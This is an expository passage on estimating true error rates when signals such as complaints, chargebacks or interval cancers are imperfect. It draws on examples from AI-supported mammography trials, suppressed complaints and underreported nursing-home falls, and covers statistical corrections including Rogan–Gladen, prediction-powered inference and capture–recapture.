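In breast screening, evidence of a missed cancer can take years to appear. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next, or within two years if there is no next screening. It may have been visible on the earlier X-ray, invisible, or not yet present. The clear result was a true error only if the cancer was visible and the readers should have recognised it.

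In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier X-rays of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. The positive predictive value of an interval cancer for a reading error was therefore at most about 31%. The true figure may be lower, because a faint shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows that a cancer followed.

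There is also no sharp line between a missed cancer and one that was not visible at screening. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists review 429 Swedish cases for *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* and used a middle category, "minimal signs", between true negatives and false negatives. Counting interval cancers also leaves out some misses. A slow-growing tumour that is missed in one screening round and found in the next counts as a success of the second round.

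The MASAI trial in Sweden used interval cancers to test AI-supported reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026.

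| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had set out to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. The estimate is imprecise even with about 53,000 women in each group, because interval cancers are rare and many have nothing to do with how well anyone read the X-ray.

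If the Swiss share applied in Sweden, and AI could not affect the cancers that reviewers could not see, an 18% rise in interval cancers would mean about 58% more misses (0.18/0.31). The trial is therefore much weaker evidence against a large rise in misses than against a large rise in interval cancers. AI might also detect cancers that reviewers cannot see, which would make this calculation too pessimistic.

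Other results make a rise in misses unlikely. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The extra detections would have raised it to about 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. Some of the extra cancers could be ones that would never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without preventing a miss. The expert panel thinks this is an unlikely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

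Radiologists still read every examination in the AI group, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. It also scored each examination from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 while two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. This cut the reading workload by 44%, but none of the normal results was automated, so the trial does not show what would happen if AI cleared women on its own.

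The study of different software versions allows a rough retrospective estimate of how many cancers the software would miss if it alone declared every examination below the top score normal. Of the cancers that screening had detected, the older version would have missed 12.9% and the newer one 6.5%. Both versions also gave less than the top score to about 55% of the interval cancers. A programme that adopted this rule might not see the misses until the women developed symptoms or came back for the next round.

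A second test can shorten the wait. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers invited women who had normal screening results but were in the top 6.9% of AI scores, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an MRI scan or no scan. The scan can find a cancer soon after the X-ray reading. But MRI can also show tumours that were invisible on the X-ray, so radiologists would still have to recheck the X-ray to decide whether the original reading was wrong. Because only women with high scores had the scan, it could not reveal cancers in women whom the AI had wrongly scored as low-risk.

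## When signals fall while errors rise

Waiting for late signals does not help if people have become less likely to send them. In the identity q = f + (s − f)·p, the signal rate q follows the error rate p only while sensitivity (s) and the false-alarm rate (f) stay constant. If either changes along with p, q can move in the opposite direction from p.

Suppose a shop switches to new support software that makes more mistakes, but customers who get a wrong answer are now half as likely to complain.

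| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Complaints about errors, per 10,000 resolutions | 200 | 160 |
| Complaints about correct resolutions | 95 | 92 |
| Signal rate | 2.95% | 2.52% |
| Errors that nobody complains about | 300 | 640 |

Errors have risen by 60% and signals have fallen by 15%. If the shop assumed that sensitivity was still 40%, it would calculate that the error rate had dropped to 3.9%. Reading the complaints would not correct this mistake, because the share that concern real errors falls only from 68% to 63%.

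Signals can fall even if sensitivity drops by less than half. They fall whenever s − f shrinks by a larger factor than p grows. Here p grows by a factor of 1.6, so signals would fall at any sensitivity below about 25%.

Small changes in the false-alarm rate f matter too, because correct resolutions are so numerous. Suppose the shop stopped reopening tickets when customers wrote to say thank you, and f dropped from 1% to 0.5%. If the old software's errors and sensitivity stayed the same, the signal rate would fall to 2.48%.

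### Why errors stop producing signals

One reason complaints can fall while errors rise is that complaining has become harder. In early 2025 the US Department of Education moved the complaint button on its student-aid website. Visitors had been able to click "Submit a Complaint" on the home page. According to a letter from five senators, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), they now had to scroll to the bottom, click "site feedback", choose "Other" in a pop-up window and follow a link. The letter quotes an email, obtained by Politico, in which a senior employee predicted fewer complaints and called this "an overall win". The department told the senators that the button's new name, "submit feedback", had also been its name until two years earlier.

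The student-aid office received more than 289,000 complaints in 2024, about matters such as loan companies, schools and the aid form rather than automated decisions in particular. The senators asked how many had arrived since the change. The office's annual report for 2025 was still missing in February 2026, according to the advocacy group Student Defense (2026), so the size of any fall is unclear. Student-loan complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reached a record of about 22,900 in the year to June 2025 (CFPB, 2026). That year began months before the button moved, so the record may have other causes, but it is a good reason not to treat a fall in one agency's complaints as a fall in problems.

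Small obstacles add up. If one person in five gives up at each of three extra steps, only 51% get through, which cuts sensitivity from 40% to about 20%. The complaints lost this way may not be mostly trivial. In the UK survey of purchases, people who expected to fail typically had more expensive products at stake than people who complained.

Sensitivity also falls when wrong answers become more convincing. In what Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, often citing real-sounding sources, and the user accepts it. In "the silent mismatch", the AI pursues a different goal from the one the user had in mind, but plausibly enough that neither mentions it. Each pattern was more common in their data than failures with a visible complaint. If the user sent only one message, though, "accepts" can only mean that the user did not object.

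In the same researchers' test of newer models, AI annotators flagged a stalled conversation in 167 of the 2,000 old ChatGPT exchanges and 8 of those with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Flags for off-topic drift fell from 74 to none, but flags for silent assumptions fell only from 316 to 199. A user can easily see that an answer is off topic but may never notice an assumption, so complaints would probably fall faster than faults. This evidence is only suggestive, because the annotators flagged possible problems rather than confirmed errors, and no user saw the new answers.

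The newer model was also much better overall, but a fluent system that is worse overall could still attract fewer complaints. Suppose 60% of people complain about an obvious error and 10% about a subtle one. An old system that makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones produces 40 complaints. A replacement that makes 10 obvious errors and 110 subtle ones produces 17 complaints, although it makes 20 more errors.

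Complaints can fall while errors rise, without anyone being fooled, if more of the errors favour the recipient. Suppose that 400 of the old software's 500 errors in the opening table were wrongly refused refunds, and half of those led to a complaint. The other 100 were refunds that the shop's policy does not allow, and nobody complained about them. The new software approves refunds more readily under the same policy, so wrong refusals fall to 320 and wrong refunds rise to 480. If customers are as willing to complain as before, complaints about errors drop from 200 to 160 while errors rise from 500 to 800, as in the table.

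Errors in the recipient's favour are usually found only if somebody else looks for them, as Michigan's auditor did with overpaid benefits. An operator that wants fewer complaints therefore has a reason to make its software too generous. If it wants fewer chargebacks, it has a reason to wrongly decline payments.

### A different mix of cases

A change in the mix of cases can change overall sensitivity even when sensitivity stays the same for each type of case. US nursing homes, for example, must record every fall that causes a major injury. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked these records against hospital claims for 42,236 falls and found that homes had failed to record 54% of the falls among short-stay residents but 27% of those among long-stay residents.

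At those rates, a home whose long-stay residents have 100 such falls a year would record 73. If it switched to short-stay residents who had 120, it would record about 55. Its records would show a 25% decrease even though injuries had risen by 20%.

Automating the easy cases leaves the software with only easy cases and the staff with only hard ones, so neither's rate can be fairly compared with the old overall rate. Suppose a shop's staff handle 10,000 tickets a month. Customers reopen 1% of the 6,000 easy ones and 7% of the 4,000 hard ones, or 3.4% overall. An AI agent then takes over the easy tickets, and customers reopen 2% of them. That is well below 3.4%, so the agent seems better than the people it replaced, although reopenings of easy tickets have doubled. The staff's rate rises to 7%, so they seem worse, although their work is as good as before. The shop can avoid both mistakes by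 comparing each type of ticket with the same type before the change.

### Groups that report at different rates

Sensitivity can also differ between groups of people. Suppose groups A and B each receive 10,000 resolutions, 5% of which are wrong. In group A, 40% of people with a wrong resolution complain, as do 1% of those with a correct one. People in group B are a quarter as likely to complain in either case. Group A then sends about four times as many complaints as group B (295 versus about 74), even though both groups received the same number of wrong resolutions.

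A gap this large can come from modest differences at each of the five steps between an error and a recorded signal. If 83% of group A's remaining errors pass each step and 63% of group B's do, then 39% of group A's errors produce a signal, compared with 10% of group B's.

Some groups are underrepresented because other people leave harm to them out of the records. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found that the agencies had left 55% of serious falls out of their assessments. They omitted a larger share of falls for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients. An operator that relied on such records would undercount harm to those patients, no matter how willing they were to complain.

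Measuring these differences is hard when nobody knows how many problems there were. A city that receives few reports of damaged trees from a neighbourhood can't tell whether the trees are healthy or the residents don't report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated the two by using duplicate reports. The first report shows that an incident exists, and later reports of the same incident show how readily people report it. If reports arrive at random at a constant rate λ, then

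λ = number of later reports / total time in which later reports could arrive

The average wait between an incident and its first report is 1/λ, where λ is the average number of reports per incident per day. For example, if a city follows 50 damaged trees for 10 days each after the first report and receives 100 more reports, λ is 100/500, or 0.2 reports per tree per day, and the average wait is 5 days.

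The researchers applied this to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from 2017 to 2020, leaving out repeat reports by the same person. They counted later reports for up to 100 days, or until the city inspected or worked on the tree if that came sooner. The table gives their estimates of the average wait for a medium-sized tree.

| Type of incident | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
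| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage to roots, sewers or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Longer waits make reports a less sensitive signal. Under the same model, the share of incidents that somebody reports within t days is 1 − e^(−λt). Within a week, residents would report 36% of illegal damage in Manhattan and 20% in Queens. If both boroughs had the same amount of damage, a one-week count of reports would still be nearly twice as high in Manhattan.

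Some neighbourhoods reported similar incidents three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in more densely populated places and in those with higher incomes and larger shares of white residents and college graduates. Liu and colleagues also found that areas with more recorded incidents per tree tended to report slightly more slowly, so the raw count would have been a poor guide to who reports.

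The exact waits are less certain than the differences between them. To fit the data, the model treats about two-thirds of incidents as attracting no further reports during the counting period, and the waits in the table don't account for this. If those incidents are hard to notice, the true waits are longer. The researchers did check the method against storms, where they knew roughly when the damage happened.

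The method works only when several people can independently report the same incident. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most automated errors are also private, such as a double charge that only the affected customer knows about. An operator might adapt the method to a fault that affects many people, such as a misleading help article, if it knew how many people had read the article.

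### Retraining on unequal signals

If the operator uses complaints to improve the system, the group that complains more gets more of the improvement. Take groups A and B again, and suppose that each round of retraining prevents as many errors as people reported in the round before.

| | Errors, A | Errors, B | Complaints about errors, A | Complaints about errors, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 200 | 50 |
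| After one round | 300 | 450 | 120 | 45 |
| After two rounds | 180 | 405 | 72 | 41 |
| After three rounds | 108 | 365 | 43 | 36 |

After three rounds, group B has more than three times as many errors as the other group, but the two send nearly the same number of justified complaints, so the operator may think it has treated them equally. Real retraining is less tidy, but the effect will be in the same direction whenever the system learns mainly from the people who report errors.

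A well-known case in healthcare shows a similar problem. Guerdan and colleagues cite a model that predicted the cost of patients' medical care as a stand-in for their medical need, which introduced racial disparities in access to care. People who get less treatment cost less, so such a model can rate patients as healthy when they have poor access to care.

If a decision also controls which outcomes anyone sees, a mistake can sustain itself. In the admissions example by Rateike and colleagues, grades understate the potential of one group, so a model that learns from grades will reject too many members of that group and never see how they would have done. The researchers give every applicant some chance of admission and also use the rejected applicants' other data. In their tests, using this data made decisions fairer and more stable than an earlier method did.

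The correction assumes that potential is equally distributed between the groups. This is reasonable for intellectual potential, but an operator cannot assume that its system's errors are equally distributed. A support system may make more mistakes with customers who write in a second language, and forcing the two groups' complaint rates to match could hide that. Experts would need to review a random sample of resolutions from each group to find out.

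### When somebody gains from a lower signal

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Payment for each assumed resolution and insurers' fear of losing an appeal both give people a reason to treat a measure as a target. If a manager rewards staff for fewer reopened tickets, staff may give better answers, or they may open a new ticket each time a customer replies.

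Merchants have tried for years to keep their chargebacks down because card networks penalise those who have too many. Until April 2025, Visa's dispute programme covered merchants with at least 100 disputes in a month and a ratio of disputes to transactions above 1% (0.9% in some years). Merchants can lower this ratio without preventing any disputes. The cases below involve the same signal, though they concern merchants' sales practices rather than automated approvals.

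The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Chargebacks911 lowered its clients' chargeback ratios by adding tiny payments from prepaid gift cards. A merchant with 150 chargebacks on 5,000 sales has a ratio of 3%, and 10,000 extra payments of $1.95 would bring it down to 1%. According to the complaint, the company ran more than four million such payments for over 30 merchants between 2013 and 2019. One executive told a client that it needed 6,775 of them to reach a target of 2.75%. The company settled, so these remain allegations, as Payments Dive notes.

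Merchants can also spread their sales over several accounts, a practice called *load balancing*. Suppose a merchant has 240 chargebacks on 12,000 sales, a ratio of 2%. If it divides them equally among three accounts, the ratio is still 2% in each, but each has only 80 chargebacks, below Visa's old minimum of 100.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the payment processor Nuvei did this for Reimage, a tech-support scheme that deceived customers. The FTC announced that Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million and that the proposed settlement bans it from load balancing to avoid monitoring. In a separate case against the processor Cliq, a court found that the defendants had helped merchants shift transactions between accounts and avoid monitoring. The court imposed $6.5 million in sanctions, according to the National Law Review.

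Nursing homes can simply leave a fall off the form. Medicare uses each home's own records to calculate its rate of serious falls, then publishes the rate and counts it toward the home's star rating. When HHS OIG compared these records with hospital claims, it found that homes with the lowest published rates (up to 2% of long-stay residents) had not reported almost two-thirds of their falls. Homes with the highest rates (5% or more) had not reported about one-third. One five-star home had reported 3 of its 13 falls, and its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

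Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a home that reports fewer of its falls will have a lower published rate, whatever its reasons. A home where 4% of residents fall and staff report a third of the falls will look safer than one where 3% fall and staff report two-thirds. The inspectors did not determine why homes failed to report. For-profit homes left out 45% of falls and government-owned ones 33%, which fits a financial motive. But rural homes left out 31% and others 48%, a larger gap that money does not obviously explain. The evidence that the published rates are misleading is therefore stronger than the evidence that homes deliberately hid falls.

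### How to tell improvement from suppression

Rewarding a lower signal can also work as intended. Nursing homes can reduce falls with good prevention programmes, and a published fall rate gives them a reason to pay for one. A support team with a target for reopened tickets may rewrite the help articles that cause most of them. Real improvement and suppression can both lower the signal, so to tell which happened, the operator needs evidence that is outside the control of the people under the target.

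Hospital claims provide this for falls. Suppose hospitals treat 100 serious falls among residents of a group of homes in one year, and the homes report 57 of them. The next year the homes report 40.

| | Falls in hospital claims | Falls the homes reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 57 | 57% |
| Second year, if prevention improved | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| Second year, if reporting got worse | 100 | 40 | 40% |

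A shop could make the same comparison between complaints about missing refunds and its payment records. Where no outside record exists, it could have experts review a random sample of resolved tickets from before and after it introduced the target. Better still, it could give the target to randomly chosen teams and review the work of teams with and without it. If the teams with the target have fewer reopened tickets but just as many errors, the target has changed what the shop records without improving its service to customers.

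Some easier checks can show that a signal is being suppressed, but they can't prove that errors have fallen. An operator can look at the number of chargebacks as well as the ratio, since padding the sales figures leaves the number unchanged. It can also look at the timing of payments. The FTC's complaint quotes an executive at Chargebacks911 who worried that running the tiny payments late in the month would alert the merchant's bank. The operator can also try to file a complaint itself, as the senators' staff did when they counted the clicks on the student-aid website.

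Medicare plans to add hospital claims to its measure of falls in nursing homes. An expert panel split evenly between two versions. One would use the claims only to correct reports in which a home recorded a fall but described the injury as minor or absent. A home could still keep a serious fall out of its published rate by not reporting it. The other version would also count falls that appear only in the claims.

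## Estimating the true error rate from imperfect signals

Most operators have no outside record like the hospital claims that exposed unreported falls, but they can create one without any proxy signal by having experts check a random sample of resolutions. If the experts find 50 errors in 1,000 reviews, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

We can also use the sample to estimate how often errors and correct resolutions produce signals. If 15 of the 50 errors produced a signal, sensitivity (s) is 30%, and if 19 of the 950 correct resolutions did, the false-alarm rate (f) is 2%. The sensitivity estimate is less certain because it is based on only 50 cases, and it could easily be off by six percentage points by chance.

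Reviewers should not know which cases produced a signal. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles were really in a catalogue, and acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which biases their labels towards it. Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) trained models on the decisions of child-abuse hotline workers where the workers seemed to agree, but warn that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief. When errors are rare, even a low rate of reviewer mistakes can distort the estimate. If 500 of 10,000 resolutions are wrong, reviewers who wrongly reject 1% of the 9,500 correct ones add 95 false errors to the 500 real ones.

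### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An operator who already knows s and f can convert a count of signals into an error rate. Solving the identity q = f + (s − f)·p for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator removes the signals that correct resolutions would produce anyway, and the denominator scales up the rest to allow for errors that produce no signal. With q = 3.4%, s = 30% and f = 2%, the estimated error rate is 0.014/0.28, or 5%. A small change in f changes this estimate greatly.

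| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 2% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 1.5% |
| 4% | −2.3% |

The estimate is this fragile because errors are rare. Correct resolutions make up 95% of the total, so one extra point of f adds almost a full point to the signal rate, while one extra point of p adds only 0.28 points. A one-point mistake in f therefore shifts the estimated error rate by about three and a half points. A mistake in the sensitivity, s, matters less. If s were 35% instead of 30%, the estimate would fall from 5% to 4.2%.

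Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives a rate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The estimate depends heavily on the one false positive. With none, it would have been 5.7%, and with two, about −1%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had the same problem, with only three labelled examples of titles that were not in its film catalogue. Three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

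A negative estimate of the error rate shows that the assumed values of s (the share of errors that produce a signal) and f (the share of correct resolutions that produce one) do not fit the data. As long as errors are more likely than correct resolutions to produce a signal, f cannot be higher than q, the share of all resolutions with a signal. If an operator sees signals on 3.4% of resolutions and knows only that s is 30%, the error rate is therefore between 0 and 11.3%.

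When the operator has to estimate s and f from reviewed cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/r] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of resolutions with a known signal status, m the number of reviewed errors and r the number of reviewed correct resolutions. With n = 10,000, m = 50 and r = 950, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points, three times the 0.7 points from counting the errors in the same 1,000 reviews. The uncertainty about f contributes more than half of the variance and the signal count only a tenth, so counting signals on more resolutions would barely reduce the standard error.

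The correction is therefore a poor choice when the operator has a random sample from the system and period being measured. It is more useful when s and f come from another source, such as a large review last year, as long as both values still hold and recent signals have had time to arrive. If the operator knew both values exactly, signals from 10,000 resolutions would be about as informative as 1,100 expert reviews. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to AI judges and proposes a way to allocate the reviewed cases that shortens the confidence interval.

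No correction can recover the error rate if the signal never occurs. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's AI agent for ordering food and drink. In 100 generated test conversations, the automatic quality gate flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. This makes q, s and f all zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. A better signal was available. In a set of 220 conversations, the system's AI judge had recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

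### Reviewing cases that produced no signal

Operators often review only the cases that produced a signal, because they find the most errors to fix there. As with the cancelled hospital orders, this gives the positive predictive value (PPV), which is 44% in the running example. It does not give the sensitivity, because nobody has counted the errors in the cases without a signal. The 150 errors that reviewers would find show only that at least 1.5% of the 10,000 resolutions were wrong.

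A PPV measured in one period also does not apply to a period with a different error rate. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, which in the notation used here is PPV = s·p/q. If the error rate doubles to 10% while s and f stay the same, the PPV rises from 44% to 62.5%. An operator might mistake this rise for an improvement in the signal.

To estimate the total, the operator has to review some quiet cases too. If m is now the share of quiet cases that are wrong, then

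p = q·PPV + (1 − q)·m

In the example, m, the error rate among quiet cases, is 350/9,660, or 3.6%, and the formula gives 0.015 + 0.035 = 5%. With 1,000 reviews, the most precise design would review about 85 signalled cases and 915 quiet ones. Its standard error would be 0.62 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.69 from a simple random sample. Even if 300 reviews of quiet cases find no errors, the error rate among quiet cases could still be about 1%, which would mean nearly 100 missed errors and a sensitivity of only 61%.

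More elaborate designs use software to pick the cases that seem most informative, then give less weight to the types they pick most often. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 payments labelled, intervals meant to contain the true fraud rate 95% of the time did so only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random selection. The researchers suspect the cause was frauds that looked safe, including 39 that the initial model rated as less than 1% likely to be fraudulent. The software seldom picked these, and a sample without them makes both the fraud rate and its uncertainty look too small. An operator who uses a signal to choose cases for review runs the same risk with errors that nobody complains about.

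### Prediction-powered inference

An operator with a random reviewed sample can still use the signals on all the other cases. In *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining scarce measurements with plentiful machine predictions, the operator starts with the signal rate for all cases and corrects it by the average gap between errors and signals in the reviewed sample:

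estimated error rate = signal rate in all cases + (error rate in sample − signal rate in sample)

Suppose 3.4% of all resolutions produced a signal. In a random sample of 1,000 resolutions, reviewers find 46 errors, and 30 cases have a signal. The sample's error rate of 4.6% is 1.6 points higher than its signal rate of 3.0%, so the estimated error rate for all resolutions is 3.4% + 1.6% = 5.0%. This is higher than the sample's error rate because signals were less common in the sample than overall, which suggests that errors were too.

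The method gives the right answer on average however bad the signal is, but a bad signal makes it less precise. When the sample is used alone, the uncertainty comes from how many errors happen to be in it. With PPI it comes mostly from how many cases have a signal that disagrees with the reviewer. In the running example, 500 of every 10,000 resolutions are errors, but the signal disagrees with the reviewer in 540, made up of 350 missed errors and 190 false alarms. PPI therefore does slightly worse than the sample alone. If the operator has signals for a very large number of cases, PPI is better only when

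PPV > p + (1 − q)/2

With p = 5% and q = 3.4%, the threshold is 53%, and this signal's PPV is 44%. The hospital measure of cancelled and re-entered orders, with a PPV of 76%, would pass a threshold like this, as would appeals against Michigan's fraud findings when few findings were wrong. (The threshold rises with the error rate.)

A later version lets the operator decide how much to trust the signal. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the signal term by a weight λ:

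estimated error rate = error rate in sample + λ × (signal rate in all cases − signal rate in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the signal. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 4.6% + 0.4 × 0.4%, or roughly 4.8%. The table compares the standard errors, in percentage points, when experts have reviewed 1,000 random cases, the operator has signals for another 10,000, and the true error rate is 5%.

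| Method | Weak signal (s = 30%, f = 2%) | Strong signal (s = 80%, f = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed sample alone | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.03 | 0.52 |
| PPI | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.65 | 0.41 |

With the strong signal, the weighted version is as precise as reviewing about 2,800 cases, but with the weak one it adds only as much precision as about 100 extra reviews.

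The ranking of the last three methods holds more generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the signal is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing pairs of AI models, with an AI judge as the signal and 40 to 50 human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with weighted PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. But the true win rates were close to 50%, and the lowest rate in their simulations was 10%, so their tests do not cover the rare errors that most operators want to count.

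*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the intervals proposed by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic improve on those from the reviewed sample alone only when that sample is large enough. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic had written that they always do. The operator has to estimate the best weight for the signal from the same scarce reviews, and when there are few, mistakes in the weight can add more error than the signal removes. For data that follow a bell curve, the rule of thumb in *No Free Lunch* is that the correlation between signal and truth must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of reviews. The weak signal's correlation is 0.34, so it would need 11 reviews under this rule. But rare errors do not follow a bell curve, and the paper's exact formula gives a break-even point of about 200 reviews for this example. This formula is for a version that splits the sample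 in two and uses each half to choose the weight for the other. Without the split, the usual calculation always produces a narrower interval than the sample alone, even when the estimate is worse.

### Estimating the total from two signals

An operator with no random sample may still have two separate signals. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They use *capture–recapture*, in which they catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

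Suppose reviewers confirm 150 errors among the cases with signal A and 100 among those with signal B, and 30 errors appear in both groups. Signal A caught 30 of B's 100 errors. If it catches the same share of all errors, its 150 errors are 30% of the total, so the total is

150 × 100 / 30 = 500

The two signals together flagged 220 different errors, so an estimated total of 500 means that another 280 would have triggered neither signal. The estimate of 500 would typically be off by about 65 due to chance.

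The estimate assumes that the two signals are independent, meaning that an error with signal A is no more or less likely to have signal B than an error without it. Obvious errors tend to produce both signals, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If staff fix an error as soon as signal A appears, the error can never produce signal B, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Both situations below produce the counts above.

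| | Errors | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Subtle errors | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| **Total if some errors are obvious** | **1,100** | **150** | **100** | **30** |
| Fixed as soon as A appears | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Not fixed early | 250 | 75 | 100 | 30 |
| **Total if staff fix half of A's errors** | **325** | **150** | **100** | **30** |

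So the same data fit 325, 500 or 1,100 errors, a much wider range than chance alone would suggest. Good records can reduce both biases. If the shop knows when staff fixed each error, it can set aside the 75 early repairs, estimate the rest at 75 × 100/30 = 250, and add the 75 back to get 325. If reviewers can sort the errors they find into obvious and subtle ones, estimating each group separately gives 100 and 1,000, for a total of 1,100. But no adjustment can count errors that neither signal could detect, such as overpaid refunds when both signals come from unhappy customers.

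The correction can be large. For the wrong-side imaging orders that Sheehan and colleagues studied, the software and the safety checklist together found 496 errors, but the formula gives an estimate of 389 × 154 / 47, or about 1,275. If errors that staff notice during the checklist are also easier for software to spot, that estimate is too low.

Two signals are certain to be independent if one of them is a random review, because the review selects decisions by chance. If a random review finds 50 errors, and 15 of them had produced signal A, then A's sensitivity is 30% and its 150 confirmed errors imply a total of 500. A modest random sample can therefore correct a capture–recapture estimate, though the same sample would also estimate the error rate directly.

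*Latent-class models* don't need confirmed errors. They treat whether each resolution was wrong as a hidden category and estimate the error rate, sensitivities and false-alarm rates that best explain how often the signals occur together. Two signals sort the resolutions into four groups, which provide three independent figures, but there are five unknowns: the error rate, and s and f for each signal. A third signal gives seven figures and seven unknowns, so the model can be solved. The Hui–Walter method instead uses two signals in two populations with different error rates and assumes that each signal has the same s and f in both, which gives six figures and six unknowns.

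These models usually assume that the signals are unrelated once we know whether a decision was correct. Customer complaints would often break this assumption, since a person who phones about a problem may also tend to leave bad ratings. The model could then separate demanding customers from patient ones and report the demanding customers' resolutions as errors. An operator could not detect this mistake from the counts and would have to review cases from each group.

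### Comparing two systems

An operator choosing between two systems may only need to know which has the lower error rate. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they judge a drug by a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. They call the quick measurement a *surrogate*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment must not help predict the outcome any further.

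For two support systems, this means that cases with a signal must be wrong equally often under both systems, and so must cases without one. The earlier example of a shop whose new software made more errors but attracted fewer complaints does not meet this condition.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 8% |
| Signal rate | 2.95% | 2.52% |
| Signalled cases that are wrong | 68% | 63% |
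| Quiet cases that are wrong | 3.1% | 6.6% |

An organization that reviewed only cases with a signal would think the criterion was nearly met. The criterion fails in the cases without a signal, where the share of errors has doubled.

Prentice's criterion suits a surrogate that comes before the outcome, as high blood pressure comes before a stroke. A complaint comes after the error, and the criterion can then reject a useful signal. Suppose the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, while the share of errors that produce a signal (s) stays at 30% and the share of correct decisions that produce one (f) stays at 2%. The criterion fails because the error rate changes both among cases with a signal (the PPV) and among cases without one. Yet the signal rate rises from 3.4% to 4.8%, and dividing this 1.4-point rise by s − f gives exactly the 5-point increase in errors. For signals that follow errors,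 a more useful requirement is that both systems have the same s and f.

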